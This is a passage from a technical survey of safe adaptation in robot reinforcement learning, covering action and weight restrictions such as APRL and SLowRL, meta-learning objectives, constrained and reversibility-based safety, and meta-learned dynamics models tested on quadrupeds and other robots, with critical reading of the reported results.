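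In a harder test, the real arm had to grasp a box without colliding with its stand. Adaptation raised the success rate from 20 to 60 per cent and eliminated the recorded safety cost. These are averages over five training runs, and every reported success rate is a multiple of 20 per cent, so the improvement may be from one successful grasp to three. The test compared only the unadapted policy with the full method, so it doesn't show which part of the method helped with grasping.

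### Actions with unfamiliar effects

The policy can also get worse by shifting towards actions that the robot has barely tried. A critic has little data on these actions, and if it overestimates the value of some, updates will make them more frequent. On a legged robot, such actions are often large, fast movements that end in a fall. Designers can rule them out by limiting each joint to a narrow range around a standing pose, but the robot may later need larger movements to walk quickly.

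Smith, Cao and Levine (2023), in *Grow Your Limits*, addressed this with an early method called APRL (adaptive policy regularization), which changes the range during learning. Training the policy normally means raising the critic's estimate Q. APRL subtracts a penalty for large actions, so the quantity to raise becomes

Q(s, a) − 10 Σ max(0, |a_i| − ε),

where a_i is the commanded position of joint i relative to the standing pose, and ε is the current limit. With ε at 0.3, a command of 0.5 costs 2 points and a command of 0.2 costs nothing (the values are invented). The limit begins small and grows slightly with every step.

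Meanwhile, a dynamics model predicts the result of each command. If the prediction error exceeds a threshold, APRL reduces the limit by a tenth, then starts expanding it again. The robot in the experiments received twenty commands a second, so five large errors in a row would cut the limit to about 59 per cent of its earlier value within a quarter of a second. The robot's movements change more slowly, because the limit affects them only through further training of the policy.

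Smith and colleagues trained a real Go1 from scratch on flat ground for about 80 minutes. It reached an average speed of 0.62 metres per second, compared with 0.44 for an earlier method with a fixed, narrow range. They also tried training without any restriction, but the robot moved too violently for them to collect even a small amount of data.

The APRL paper compared falls during training only in simulation. There, APRL led to far fewer falls than unrestricted learning, and the robot eventually walked almost as well. A version whose limit on commands grew steadily, regardless of prediction errors, fell too often to be practical on hardware, so the feedback from the prediction model appears to matter. A version that clipped commands at the limit, instead of penalising commands beyond it during training, fell even more.

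APRL also discards its networks' weights from time to time and retrains them from the stored data, which makes the policy temporarily worse. It does this because it trains many times on every stored step, and networks trained so heavily on early data can lose their capacity to learn from later data. On the real robot, one such reset caused walking speed to dip at 40,000 steps.

Smith and colleagues say that APRL reduces falls but doesn't aim to prevent them all, so it is not a proper safety mechanism, and they warn that this could be a serious problem for larger robots. The prediction error is also known only after the robot has moved. Daneshmand and colleagues add that the approach relies on small movements being safe. They are safe for a quadruped standing on four feet, but a two-legged robot that has to balance continuously can fall by moving too little.

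### Low-rank adaptation

Daneshmand and colleagues restrict the policy's weights instead of its actions. Each layer of the network multiplies its input x by a table of weights W₀. Their method, SLowRL, freezes W₀ and trains a small correction beside it:

h = W₀x + BAx.

This technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), comes from work on large language models. In its smallest form, rank one, A is a single row of numbers and B a single column. Ax is then one number, calculated from the layer's input, that sets how far the layer's output shifts in the fixed direction B. A hypothetical layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights in W₀ but only 512 in A and B combined. Across its tasks, SLowRL trains about 99 per cent fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, which updates every weight.

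B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and the robot initially moves exactly as it did before adaptation, as with SHOES. A starts with random numbers because the learning signal for each is multiplied by the other, so if both started at zero, neither could change.

SLowRL also has a safety filter that hands control to a recovery policy when the robot tilts too far. Daneshmand and colleagues compared three set-ups on trotting and jumping with a Unitree Go2 quadruped. They deliberately started from a policy that aggressive updates would easily disrupt. The table gives the average number of failures, such as falls and collisions, over four training runs.

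| Set-up | Trot | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 14.25 | 69 |
| Full fine-tuning with the safety filter | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| SLowRL: low-rank update with the safety filter | 0 | 2 |

Adding the filter to full fine-tuning prevented 47 per cent of the failures in trotting and 75 per cent in jumping. Switching to the low-rank update while keeping the filter eliminated all the remaining failures in trotting and 89 per cent of those remaining in jumping. Both changes therefore appear to help, though in jumping the filter prevented more failures (about 51 per run) than the low-rank update (about 15).

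Daneshmand and colleagues suggest that the low-rank restriction itself works like a recovery policy, but the comparison did not include the only set-up that could test this, a low-rank update without the filter. The learning rate was also ten times higher for SLowRL, because each kind of update had its own best setting. Failures were reported per run, not per minute, so we can't tell whether SLowRL was safer at each moment or just finished sooner.

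The paper's reporting is also careless. For jumping with full fine-tuning and the filter, the text gives 27 failures but the table gives 17.5. The text claims a zero-failure rate for SLowRL, but the table shows failures for jumping. The table also has an "x" in place of the figure for unfiltered jumping. It is unclear whether the failures occurred in simulation or on hardware. The section on the real robot covers only jumping and compares SLowRL only with filtered fine-tuning, so at least the trotting results probably come from simulation. Even if they came from hardware, four runs without a failure would be weak evidence of safety.

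Daneshmand and colleagues argue that the benefit arises because a restricted update cannot easily produce violent switching between extreme commands. Their measurements support this only in part, because commands also became smoother overall with full fine-tuning, though by less than with SLowRL. From the start to the end of training, the change between successive commands in trotting fell by 89 per cent with SLowRL and 39 per cent with full fine-tuning. In jumping, it fell by 36 and 6 per cent respectively. Brief spikes during training could still have caused falls without affecting this comparison of start and finish.

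SLowRL's reported 46.5 per cent cut in training time is the average of a 38 per cent saving for trotting and a 55 per cent saving for jumping, both measured in transfer between two simulators. Daneshmand and colleagues attribute the saving to fewer falls and restarts. This is doubtful because, in their own results, full fine-tuning learned at almost the same pace with and without the filter. SLowRL's smaller number of trainable parameters is a more likely reason.

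On the real robot, SLowRL raised the average reward for jumping from −19 to −7 in 60 minutes, while full fine-tuning with the filter levelled off near −15. This is the strongest evidence that a low-rank update can work on hardware, but it covers reward on only one task, and the real-robot results do not include a separate count of falls.

### When the change is large

Limiting how far a policy can move from its old behaviour may prevent it from adapting enough. The quadruped might need only a lower stance to carry the box on its back, but it needs a different gait if a leg breaks. The robot may then keep falling for longer than it would if the policy could change more.

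Daneshmand and colleagues partly concede this. They tested SLowRL only on flat ground with moderate disturbances, and they write that stairs or debris may need a higher-rank correction. In their simulated tests, the policy learned more slowly with ranks two, four and eight than with rank one, and performed no better after 230 minutes. That result is weak evidence about stairs, because the policy only had to adjust to another simulator's physics, and a small correction may have been enough for that.

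The objection applies more to some restraints than to others. A low-rank update limits the directions in which the weights can change but not the distance, so a policy that starts at its trained behaviour can still end up far from it. Josifovski and colleagues' penalty allows any direction but penalises distance, especially for important weights. Less frequent policy updates limit neither. They only slow the change, so they should still allow a large one if the robot survives long enough.

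Smith and colleagues tested a sudden, fairly large change on hardware by freezing the Go1's right rear thigh joint. At first, the policy trained with APRL performed much worse than the one trained with a fixed, narrow range. After another 3,000 steps of learning with APRL, or two and a half minutes, it had largely made up the difference. A policy whose restrictions loosen with experience can therefore adapt to at least some faults.

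Removing all restraint is not realistic, given what happened when Smith and colleagues tried it. A designer could start with tight limits and relax them when learning stalls, but the robot would need a way to detect that its situation has changed. Josifovski and colleagues' method has no way to detect this, and it assumes that real conditions stay within the range covered in simulation. APRL does respond to such a change, but by narrowing the allowed actions. This protects the robot while its predictions are poor but delays the discovery of any new gait that depends on large movements.

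## Whether performance during adaptation should count

Even if a designer tightly restricts the updates, an adapting robot performs worse for a time than it eventually will. In meta-learning, the designer chooses whether the outer-loop objective includes performance during this period. That choice affects how the robot behaves in its first minutes on a new floor, and therefore how likely it is to fall.

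### Free episodes

Beck and colleagues write the meta-learning objective so that this choice appears as a single number, K:

J(θ) = E_M [ E_D [ G(τ_K) + G(τ_(K+1)) + … + G(τ_(H−1)) ] ].

M is a task picked at random from the training tasks, and the robot adapts to it over a trial of H episodes, numbered from 0 to H − 1. D is the data from the whole trial, and G(τ_h) is the return of episode h. The outer loop adjusts the meta-parameters θ to raise the expected sum of returns from episode K onward. Every episode counts when K = 0, while K = 3 makes the first three free exploration episodes, whose returns do not affect the score.

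The simplest version of MAML has K = 1 and H = 2. The first episode supplies data for the learning step, and the second tests the updated policy. RL² has K = 0. A variant, E-RL², keeps the recurrent network but zeroes the rewards of the first K episodes in the outer loop, so the designer can change K without changing the kind of inner loop.

Free episodes favour risky probing because the objective counts the later benefits of a probe but not the reward lost during it. By sprinting across the wet tiles, the quadruped would quickly learn how much grip it has. If it falls, it loses only reward that would not have counted, and what it learns can raise its return later. A careful walk reveals less and earns reward that does not count. Beck and colleagues write that a free period "enables more risk-taking". Their robot chef might use free episodes to search every drawer before it starts to cook,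 whereas with K = 0 it might look for utensils while the water boils.

### Bayes-optimal adaptation

The policy that maximises the objective with K = 0 is called Bayes-optimal. It acts on a belief, which assigns a probability to each task the robot may be facing and changes by Bayes' rule with every observation. Beck and colleagues describe this as a decision process whose state is the pair (s, b), where s is the physical state and b the belief. The reward for an action is its average over the tasks that the belief allows:

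R⁺(s, b, a) = E_(R∼b) [ R(s, a) ].

At each step, the policy chooses the action with the highest expected return over the rest of the trial. An action can therefore be worthwhile for its immediate reward, for what it reveals, or for both.

Suppose the quadruped's belief gives a probability of 0.6 that the tiles have enough grip for a long stride (all the numbers here are invented). A long stride earns 10 per episode if they do and 0 if they don't, while a short stride earns 8 either way. With one episode left, the short stride is better, because the long one earns only 6 on average. With n episodes left, the robot can try the long stride once and go back to the short one if it fails. On average this earns

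0.6 × 10n + 0.4 × 8(n − 1) = 9.2n − 3.2,

compared with 8n for using the short stride throughout. The attempt pays off only if at least three episodes remain. If the first episode were free, the attempt would pay off even with a single episode to follow.

Nobody can calculate the Bayes-optimal policy exactly except in very simple problems, so practical methods approximate it. Some methods explore less selectively than that policy would. For example, PEARL, a widely used meta-learning method, samples one task from its belief and acts for a whole episode as if that task were the true one. In the example, it would try the long stride 60 per cent of the time even with one episode left.

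A Bayes-optimal policy can be unsafe because it optimizes only what the reward function contains. If the only penalty for a fall is some lost reward, the policy allows a fall whenever the information gained is expected to raise later reward by more than the fall reduces it.

### The argument for counting it

The case for including early performance can be set out in four premises:

1. Adapting on a robot requires acting.
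2. Some of the actions taken while adapting are worse than those of the final policy.
3. On hardware, some of these actions have lasting costs.
4. Later success does not undo those costs.

Therefore, performance during adaptation must count.

Much adaptation may not require the robot to act. An engineer could weigh the box, add it to the simulator and retrain the policy overnight, or retrain it on logged data from earlier walks. This is usually the better choice where it is possible, but updating the simulator requires someone to know what has changed, and logs cover only conditions the robot has already met. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) splits learning between simulation and the real task. Its learner may break safety constraints freely in simulated training, but it can then learn about the unknown real task only by acting.

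A strong starting policy is a more serious challenge to the argument for counting performance during adaptation. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start with a conservative policy from simulation or logged data, and return control to it whenever new behaviour might exceed a safety budget. They tolerate poor performance during learning but not unsafe behaviour. This exposes a weakness in the argument, because an action can earn less reward without doing harm. However, their guarantee assumes that the conservative policy is safe under every plausible version of the real dynamics, and a 7 kg box outside the training range may violate that assumption.

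The premise about lasting costs is weak for robots that are cheap and quick to repair, like the Open Ant. If only the robot is at risk, its designer may reasonably prefer faster learning to fewer falls. But the low price is irrelevant if the robot can injure people or break their belongings.

When robots in a fleet share data, the data from one robot's fall may help a thousand others avoid the same fall, so the benefit can far outweigh the damage. This is true only if the robots face similar tasks. If each of a thousand robots has to explore a different kitchen, with a 30 per cent chance of falling as it does so, about 300 of them will fall. Even when the tasks are similar, a benefit to other customers cannot justify injuring one of them.

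The argument therefore holds for lasting harm, though its weight depends on the robot and its surroundings. It does not show that a low return must also count, because that depends on whether anyone needs the robot to work while it adapts. For example, a slow hour in a warehouse loses the owner an hour's work, but may lose nothing if it happens overnight.

### A ten-episode example

An objective based on return can also favor the strategy more likely to cause harm, as an invented trial of ten episodes shows. A bold strategy tries a fast gait at once. It earns 0 in the first episode and 10 in each of the other nine, for a total of 90, but has a 0.3 probability of falling in the first. A cautious strategy earns 6, 7 and 8, then 9 in each of the other seven episodes, for a total of 84, and never falls.

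| How the trial is scored | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| K = 1, free reset after a fall | 90 | 78 |
| K = 0, free reset after a fall | 90 | 84 |
| K = 0, charge of 40 per fall | 78 | 84 |
| K = 1, a fall ends the trial | 63 | 78 |
| K = 0, a fall ends the trial | 63 | 84 |

Counting the first episode cuts the bold strategy's lead from 12 to 6 but does not reverse it. The bold strategy has only one bad episode, and the training simulator applies no penalty for resetting the robot after a fall. Counting early return is therefore not enough without such a penalty. The simulated falls do no harm, but the outer loop learns a strategy from them that the robot will then use on hardware.

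A penalty of 40 per fall lowers the bold strategy's average return by 0.3 × 40 = 12, which is enough for the cautious strategy to win at K = 0. Any penalty above 20 would be enough. With K = 1, however, the first episode's return isn't counted, so a penalty applied in that episode has no effect and the bold strategy still wins by 90 to 78. A designer who penalises falls but doesn't count the early episodes may get no protection from the penalty when the robot most needs it.

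If a fall instead ends the trial with no further reward, the bold strategy earns 0.7 × 90 = 63 and loses under either K. A fall now lowers the score even if it happens in a free episode, because a broken robot earns nothing in the episodes that count.

The length of the trial also matters. At K = 0 with free resets, the bold strategy leads by H − 4 in a trial of H episodes. Over 100 episodes it leads by 96, so an expected penalty of 12 makes little difference. If a fall ends the trial, the cautious strategy wins at any length. So a fixed penalty that seems severe in a short simulated trial may be far too small for a robot that is meant to work for years.

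### When counting early return impedes learning

K = 0 faces a practical objection, even if the designer cares about every episode. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, argue that training on total reward can teach a network not to explore at all. Early in training, the network cannot yet use what exploration reveals well, so exploring lowers its total reward. Training then discourages exploration, so the network never learns to use what exploration would reveal.

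First-Explore trains one policy only to gather useful information and another only to earn reward. After training, it uses the number of exploration episodes that gives the highest total reward. In one test, the learner chose repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards, one of which was always better than average but never the best. First-Explore earned 127.7, compared with 56.1 for RL². In a maze that required giving up reward early on, First-Explore scored 0.47 and RL² scored 0.

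These results concern how to train a policy, since First-Explore still counts the early episodes when setting how long to explore. None of the tests involved a robot that could break. On hardware, an exploration policy trained without regard to its own return would have no incentive to avoid falls unless the designer added one. A separate limit on harm could provide that incentive while still letting the return drop during exploration.

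### Constrained decision processes

A constrained decision process separates harm from reward. The learner has to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r is the expected return, J_c is the expected cost of an episode, and d is the budget. If each fall costs 1 and there is no discounting, J_c is the expected number of falls per episode. The designer no longer needs to decide how much reward a fall is worth, and a long trial cannot make the limit insignificant. Wendl and colleagues add that the separation keeps a policy from achieving high reward through harmful behaviour.

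The budget can still permit more falls than it appears to. A limit of d = 0.1 falls per episode permits an average of 50 falls in 500 episodes. To permit an average of one, the designer has to set d to 0.002, and showing with 95 per cent confidence that a fixed policy meets that limit would take about 1,500 episodes without a fall. Many formulations also discount later falls. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fall 200 steps into an episode counts as 0.13 of a fall, so the same budget permits more falls late in an episode.

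An average can also hide where the harm occurs. Khattar, Ding and Sel (2024) prove bounds on constraint violations averaged over tasks in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A robot that never falls on nine floors but falls once in every episode on a tenth averages 0.1 falls per episode across all ten, and that low average does little for the owner of the tenth floor.

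Averages over time have a similar weakness. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) distinguishes between the average chance of catastrophe going to zero and the total chance going to zero. Suppose the chance of breaking the robot in the nth episode is 0.1/n, which is 10 per cent in the first episode and 5 per cent in the second. After 500 episodes, the average chance per episode is below 0.2 per cent, but the probability that the robot has broken is about one half.

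A constraint on probability limits the chance of any violation over a stated period. The period matters because a failure rate of one in 10,000 control steps amounts to 18 failures an hour at fifty steps a second.

The strictest standard for performance during adaptation applies at every step. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) requires that, with high probability, the robot never enter an unsafe state. The method estimates this probability from the robot's physical state and its belief about the task. The belief matters because a fast turn may be acceptable only if the robot has good evidence that the floor is dry.

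They tested this on HalfCheetah, with a speed limit as the constraint. Standard PEARL earned high returns but often broke the limit. A version with a constraint on expected cost broke it less often, but its violation rate was still well above zero, while the rate for their own method was close to zero. These results fit their claim that constraints on the average are too weak, but their method also replaced unsafe actions during operation, so the type of constraint may not explain the whole difference. They ran the tests only in simulation, with three training runs per method.

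When a robot learns on hardware, it also matters greatly whether a constraint applies only to the final policy or to every policy the robot uses along the way. In the ten-episode example, the bold strategy averages 0.03 falls per episode over the trial, and its final gait never falls. It would therefore meet a budget of 0.1 falls per episode whether the budget applied to the trial average or to the final gait. It would fail only if the budget applied to each episode separately, because the expected number of falls in the first episode is 0.3.

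Ni and Kamgarpour require the constraint to hold throughout learning, as do Wendl and colleagues. Ni and Kamgarpour call this safe exploration, but they define a safe policy by its expected cost, so a robot can fall sometimes and still satisfy the constraint. Their method also needs a single policy that satisfies the constraint, with some margin, on every task the robot may meet. Standing still might qualify for a quadruped on level ground, but a two-legged robot may have no such policy. Their paper's only experiment uses a simulated grid.

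### Reversibility

Under a budget, a fall that the robot can get up from and one that ends its working life differ in how much of the budget they use. Another approach is to rule out mistakes from which the robot cannot recover. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that most learning algorithms with formal performance guarantees essentially rely on trying every behaviour. This is unsuitable for a robot when one of those behaviours could destroy it.

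Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, traced the problem to an assumption called ergodicity, that the learner can reach any state from any other. A simulator with a reset button satisfies it, but a crashed helicopter does not. They therefore required that the robot always keep a way back. If exploration stops at a random time T, there must be a return policy such that

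E [ P(the robot gets from s_T back to s₀) ] ≥ δ.

Here s₀ is the home state, s_T is the state when exploration stops, and δ is a safety level that the designer chooses. The average covers the possible stopping times, the course of exploration, and the robot's uncertainty about its surroundings. Moldovan and Abbeel did not set δ to 1 in general, because almost every real system has a small chance that it will break no matter what it does.

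The robot must be able to choose the return policy using what it knows. A rover may be certain that a valley has an exit but not know whether the exit is to the north or the south. If the wrong choice would trap the rover, entering the valley is unsafe even though an exit exists. A designer also cannot label individual states as safe or unsafe, because the same state can be part of both a safe plan and an unsafe one.

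Checking whether a policy meets the requirement can be computationally intractable, so Moldovan and Abbeel used a stricter condition that is easier to check. They tested it on a simulated Mars rover that could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. They measured exploration by how much uncertainty the rover removed from its height map. The rover scored 3,214 with unrestricted exploration because it soon got stuck in a crater. It scored 7,680 under a very strict requirement (δ = 0.98) and 35,975 under a moderate one (δ = 0.70).

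Being able to return is not enough for safety, because a robot might get home after an unacceptable action. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore requires both safe states along the way and a safe route back. Wear is harder to handle, since a quadruped with worn gears can return to its starting pose but not to its original condition. If the home state included the condition of the gears, any movement that wore them would be irreversible, and the robot could hardly move at all. Gradual wear therefore needs a separate limit on its total, even when a requirement to return keeps the robot out of hazards such as craters.

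## Meta-learned models of the robot's dynamics

A designer can meta-learn a dynamics model, a network that predicts the result of an action, and leave the choice of actions to a planner. The outer loop then scores the model's predictions rather than return, so the designer does not have to decide whether to count early return. How safely the robot moves while adapting depends on how accurate the predictions are and on what the planner's reward penalises. Most real-robot tests of this approach and its main alternatives date from 2016 to 2022, and they mainly measured how fast a robot recovered.

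### Training a model for quick correction

As the robot moves, Nagabandi and colleagues compare the model's last M predictions with what the sensors measured, then change the weights θ by one gradient step:

θ′ = θ + α ∇ (1/M) Σ log p_θ(s_(m+1) | s_m, a_m).

Here p_θ is the probability the model gave to the state that actually followed, and α is the step size. If the predictions have a fixed spread, as in the simulated experiments, raising this probability is equivalent to reducing the squared prediction error. M was 16 or 32 time steps in the simulated running and walking tasks.

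As when MAML trains a policy, the outer loop searches for the starting weights from which this step helps most, but here it judges them by prediction error:

min_θ E_T [ L_new( θ − α∇L_old(θ) ) ].

L_old is the prediction error on the data used for the step, L_new is the error on other data from the same task T, and E_T averages over tasks. Nagabandi and colleagues treat each short stretch of time as a task. They use the last M time steps as the old data and the next few as the new data, so nobody has to tell the robot when the floor has changed.

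Two models that make the same predictions can adapt at different speeds if their initial weights differ. Suppose a model predicts how far a push moves the quadruped by multiplying the push by two weights, u and v (all the numbers here are invented). With u = v = 1.41, it predicts that a push of 1 will move the robot 2 cm. On wet tiles the robot moves only 1 cm, and a gradient step of size 0.1 lowers the prediction to 1.6 cm. With u = 3.13 and v = 0.64, the initial prediction is also 2 cm, but a step of the same size lowers it to 1.0 cm. If the robot had moved 3 cm on a floor with more grip, the step would have raised the prediction to 3.0 cm. An outer loop trained on both floors would therefore favour the second pair of weights.

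To find such weights, the outer loop has to work out how a change in θ alters the outcome of the step. It follows the gradient

(I − α∇²L_old(θ)) ∇L_new(θ′),

where I is the identity matrix and ∇²L_old contains the second derivatives of the error. These are expensive to compute for a large network, so cheaper first-order methods avoid them.

After the model's step, the planner samples many random sequences of actions, predicts the outcome of each and adds up the rewards. The robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence. The weights then return to θ, and the cycle repeats.

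Returning to θ prevents a bad update from affecting later ones and preserves what the model learned in training. But a robot that has lost a leg must then infer the loss again at every step. For the first M steps after the leg breaks, some of the recent data still come from before the break, so the correction is likely to be weakest just after the damage, when the robot may be closest to falling.

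The recurrent alternative, like RL², updates a memory h instead of the weights:

h_t = g(h_(t−1), s_t, a_(t−1)).

The model uses h_t as an additional input, and the outer loop trains the update rule g. In simulation, this version did well when a longer history helped identify the conditions, but the gradient version performed better overall. Because real-robot experiments are costly, Nagabandi and colleagues tested only the gradient version on hardware.

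### The millirobot tests

The real robot was small and had six legs and two motors, each driving the three legs on one side. An external computer set the speed of each motor ten times a second.

For meta-training, the robot moved at random for about 30 minutes each on carpet, styrofoam and artificial turf, which gave about 90 minutes of real data. The only safeguard that Nagabandi and colleagues describe is a policy that kept the robot inside the test area. The paper's often quoted figure of 1.5 to 3 hours refers to the simulated tasks, where methods without a dynamics model used the equivalent of about two days. Nagabandi and colleagues call this a thousandfold saving, but two days is only 16 to 32 times as long.

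Nagabandi and colleagues compared their meta-learned model with an ordinary dynamics model that never changed, and with the same ordinary model updated by gradient steps on recent data. The second comparison isolates the benefit of meta-training.

On the three training surfaces, meta-learning made no clear difference. The robot followed four paths on each surface, and the score measured how far it strayed from them. The average score over the twelve combinations was 4.23 for the meta-learned model and 4.24 for the unchanging one.

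The meta-learned model's advantage appeared under conditions missing from the training data, including a missing leg, new terrains and slopes, errors in the measured position, and a payload to pull. The model clearly outperformed both baselines, according to the paper, which plots these results without giving values. With adaptation, the robot drifted less after losing a leg and no longer slid sideways down a slope.

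In these tests, Nagabandi and colleagues measured only how well the robot followed its path. They did not count falls or breakage. They mention that the robot's linkages deteriorate over time but did not measure this wear.

### Several starting points

One set of starting weights may be a poor compromise when the training situations have little in common. *Fast Online Adaptation in Robotics through Meta-Learning Embeddings of Simulated Priors* (Kaushik, Anne and Mouret, 2020) addressed this with a method called FAMLE, which gives each simulated situation an embedding, a short list of numbers h that the model receives as an additional input. The outer loop trains the shared weights and all the embeddings together.

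On the robot, FAMLE picks the embedding that makes the last M observations most probable:

h* = argmax_h Σ log p_θ(s_(m+1) | s_m, a_m, h).

It then takes a few gradient steps on both the weights and this embedding. So a robot with a jammed knee can start from what the model learned about a similar jam, instead of from an average over jams, slippery floors and faulty sensors.

FAMLE's meta-training data came entirely from simulation, but two of its four tests used real robots. In one, a quadruped with twelve joints had to reach a goal 2.5 metres away. Its 20 training situations each involved either a blocked joint or an error in the measured orientation. In the other, an eight-motor quadruped called Minitaur had to learn to walk after meta-training on simulated robots with different friction levels and body weights. The table gives the hardware results. For the twelve-joint quadruped, the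 percentage is the share of ten runs that reached the goal.

| Real robot and situation | FAMLE | One starting point (MAML) | Model learned from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped, orientation off by 30° | 100%, 63 s | 40%, 120 s | 0% |
| Quadruped, one blocked leg | 100%, 84 s | 40%, 152 s | 0% |
| Quadruped, both faults | 100%, 81 s | 40%, 155 s | 0% |
| Minitaur, learning to walk | 4.8 m after 60 s | 1.6 m after 90 s | 0.3 m after 130 s |

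For the MAML version, the success rates are more informative than the times. Runs ended after 80 control steps, which is hard to reconcile with the average of 79.5 steps and spread of 6.1 that the paper reports for the last quadruped condition. The paper's largest speed-up, about 500 per cent, comes from a simulated four-legged "ant". For the real robots, it reports speed-ups of about 66 and 50 per cent.

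Planning was also easier than it would have been if the planner had to choose every joint movement. Once a second, it chose four numbers that adjusted a built-in rhythmic gait. Kaushik and colleagues had been unable to learn a full model of either real robot that was accurate enough for planning. The built-in gait probably also ruled out many violent movements, so the results provide little evidence about safety with direct control of the joints. The researchers measured time, distance and success, but not falls, breakage or wear.

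### Failures outside the training range

In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Motor Control in Changing Robot Dynamics and Environments*, Anne, Wilkinson and Li (2021) removed the built-in gait. Their planner chose joint positions 50 times a second for SpotMicro, a small quadruped that they studied only in simulation.

The method worked well in conditions close to those in training. After meta-training on friction coefficients of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the robot walked farther across the range from 0.1 to 0.8 than it did with controllers trained for a single coefficient. As the floor became more slippery during a run, the method switched to the embedding for a lower coefficient, using only the last tenth of a second of data.

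In a harder test, Anne and colleagues meta-trained the model with a motor blocked in one leg, then damaged a different leg to see whether the robot would adapt faster than by learning from scratch. The robot did not adapt to the new damage at all. They give no figures for this test.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. For a model f with a single output, one small gradient step on the squared error changes the prediction for a state and action x by about

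(α/M) Σ (y_i − f(x_i)) ∇f(x_i)·∇f(x).

Each x_i is a recent state and action, and y_i is the measured result. The product ∇f(x_i)·∇f(x) determines how much an error at x_i changes the prediction at x. Meta-training adjusts these products so that the errors seen in training lead to useful corrections. If the front left motor was blocked in training, an unexpected lack of movement there can correct many predictions about that leg at once. If training did not include faults in the right hind leg, the products were not adjusted for them, so an error there may correct little or change the wrong predictions.

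Broader training should therefore help, and Nagabandi and colleagues found some evidence that it does. They trained models of a simulated arm on equal amounts of data but different ranges of outside force. The model trained on the widest range performed best, and the one trained without any outside force performed worst. Three models trained on intermediate ranges performed about equally well under a force absent from their training data, so the data do not have to include the exact condition the robot will face.

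Their simulated ant adapted to the loss of a leg that had always worked in training, which seems to contradict the blocked-leg result. But the ant's training included failures of other legs, so the model may have learned something general about losing one. The robots and algorithms also differed. Anne and colleagues used a first-order method called Reptile, and they suggest, but did not test, that MAML might have adapted better because it uses second derivatives.

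### Planning with a wrong model

A planner with a wrong model favours plans that the model overrates, much as a policy update with a wrong critic favours overrated actions. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the model misjudges each by an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The chosen plan will look about 3.2 points better than it is. Errors in a real model are correlated, so the figure will differ.

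A bad plan from a wrong model can strain a robot even when the robot does not move. Kaushik and colleagues report that with a model trained only on data from the standard simulation, the simulated Minitaur walked forward immediately, but the real one failed to move and its motors exceeded their current limits.

A model with a fixed spread gives the planner no sign of such errors, because the spread is the same on familiar ground as it is after an unfamiliar failure. Replanning at every step limits how far the errors build up, but it cannot undo a first action that has tipped the robot over. If the gradient step fails to correct the error, the planner may choose the same harmful action again. The problem is worse if a safety check relies on the same predictions.

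The designer can restrict the planner's choices instead. Anne and colleagues limited the speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the joint movements that their planner considered. Measured jerk fell from about 13,000 to 2,400 radians per second cubed, and the simulated robot walked 3.16 metres in ten seconds instead of 1.64. Jerk was the closest proxy for wear in their experiments, and lowering it did not require an accurate model.

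### Trial-and-error damage recovery

A planner can also take the model's uncertainty into account. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) did this without meta-learning. Its method, RTE, first uses a simulator of the undamaged robot to find about 1,500 actions for a six-legged walker, each a three-second gait that takes the robot to a different nearby point. RTE relies on some of these gaits making little use of whichever leg later fails, so that they still work after the damage.

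After each gait, a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty, corrects the expected outcomes. Ignoring measurement noise, the share of the first correction that carries over to another gait is

exp(−d²/l²),

where d is the distance between the gaits' end points in simulation, and l, with the paper's settings, corresponds to about 12 cm. A gait that ends 12 cm away thus receives 37 per cent of the correction, and one that ends 24 cm away receives only 2 per cent. Learning is therefore quite local, and the robot may need to try several gaits before it finds good ones.

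The planner simulates possible routes using outcomes drawn from these uncertain predictions. A route earns 100 points for reaching the target and loses 1,000 for a collision. If a gait's outcome is uncertain, some simulated routes that use it near a wall will end in a collision, so the planner tends to choose a different gait.

Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues removed the middle right leg of a real robot and ran five trials in each of two arenas. With the same planner, learning reduced the median number of gaits needed to reach each target from 28 to 13 in one arena and from 25 to 18 in the other. Thirteen gaits take 39 seconds of movement, but the planner also computed for up to a minute before each gait. An external camera system tracked the robot's position, and the planner was given the locations of the obstacles.

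RTE does not need prior training on a particular kind of damage, which is an advantage when nobody simulated the failure. However, the robot can only use its existing gaits and cannot correct its course during a three-second attempt. On simulated six-legged robots, RTE recovered 52 to 80 per cent of the original performance, depending on the damage and terrain.

Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues warn that too many trials may damage a robot further. They report the number of gaits per target and show that the robot's paths stayed clearer of obstacles with learning, but they do not report counts of falls, further breakage or wear.

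### Learning a world model from scratch

The robots in *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) learned directly from real experience, without a simulator or earlier training tasks. They learned a world model, which is a dynamics model that also predicts rewards. The method trained a policy and critic on 16-step sequences imagined by this model, instead of planning at every step. Most of the policy's training could therefore use imagined data while the robot kept collecting real data.

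Wu and colleagues used a world model to train an A1 quadruped that started on its back. It learned to roll over within five minutes, could stand after about 25, and walked after about an hour. In the same experiment, SAC, which has no world model, only learned to roll over, and people had to free the robot's legs after they locked in position. The researchers then repeatedly pushed the walking robot with a pole. Within ten minutes of further learning, it could withstand light pushes and quickly get back on its feet after hard ones.

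These results come from a single training run per method, so they show that a robot can learn to walk this quickly but not how reliably it does so. That hour included a lot of poor behaviour that FAMLE's robots could skip because their models had already learned from simulated data.

Adaptation could take much longer. A robot arm had learned at night to pick up objects using camera images, and its performance collapsed when sunlight fell across the scene the next morning. The arm needed about five hours to recover. A slow arm can probably perform badly for that long without much harm, but a walking robot might fall many times.

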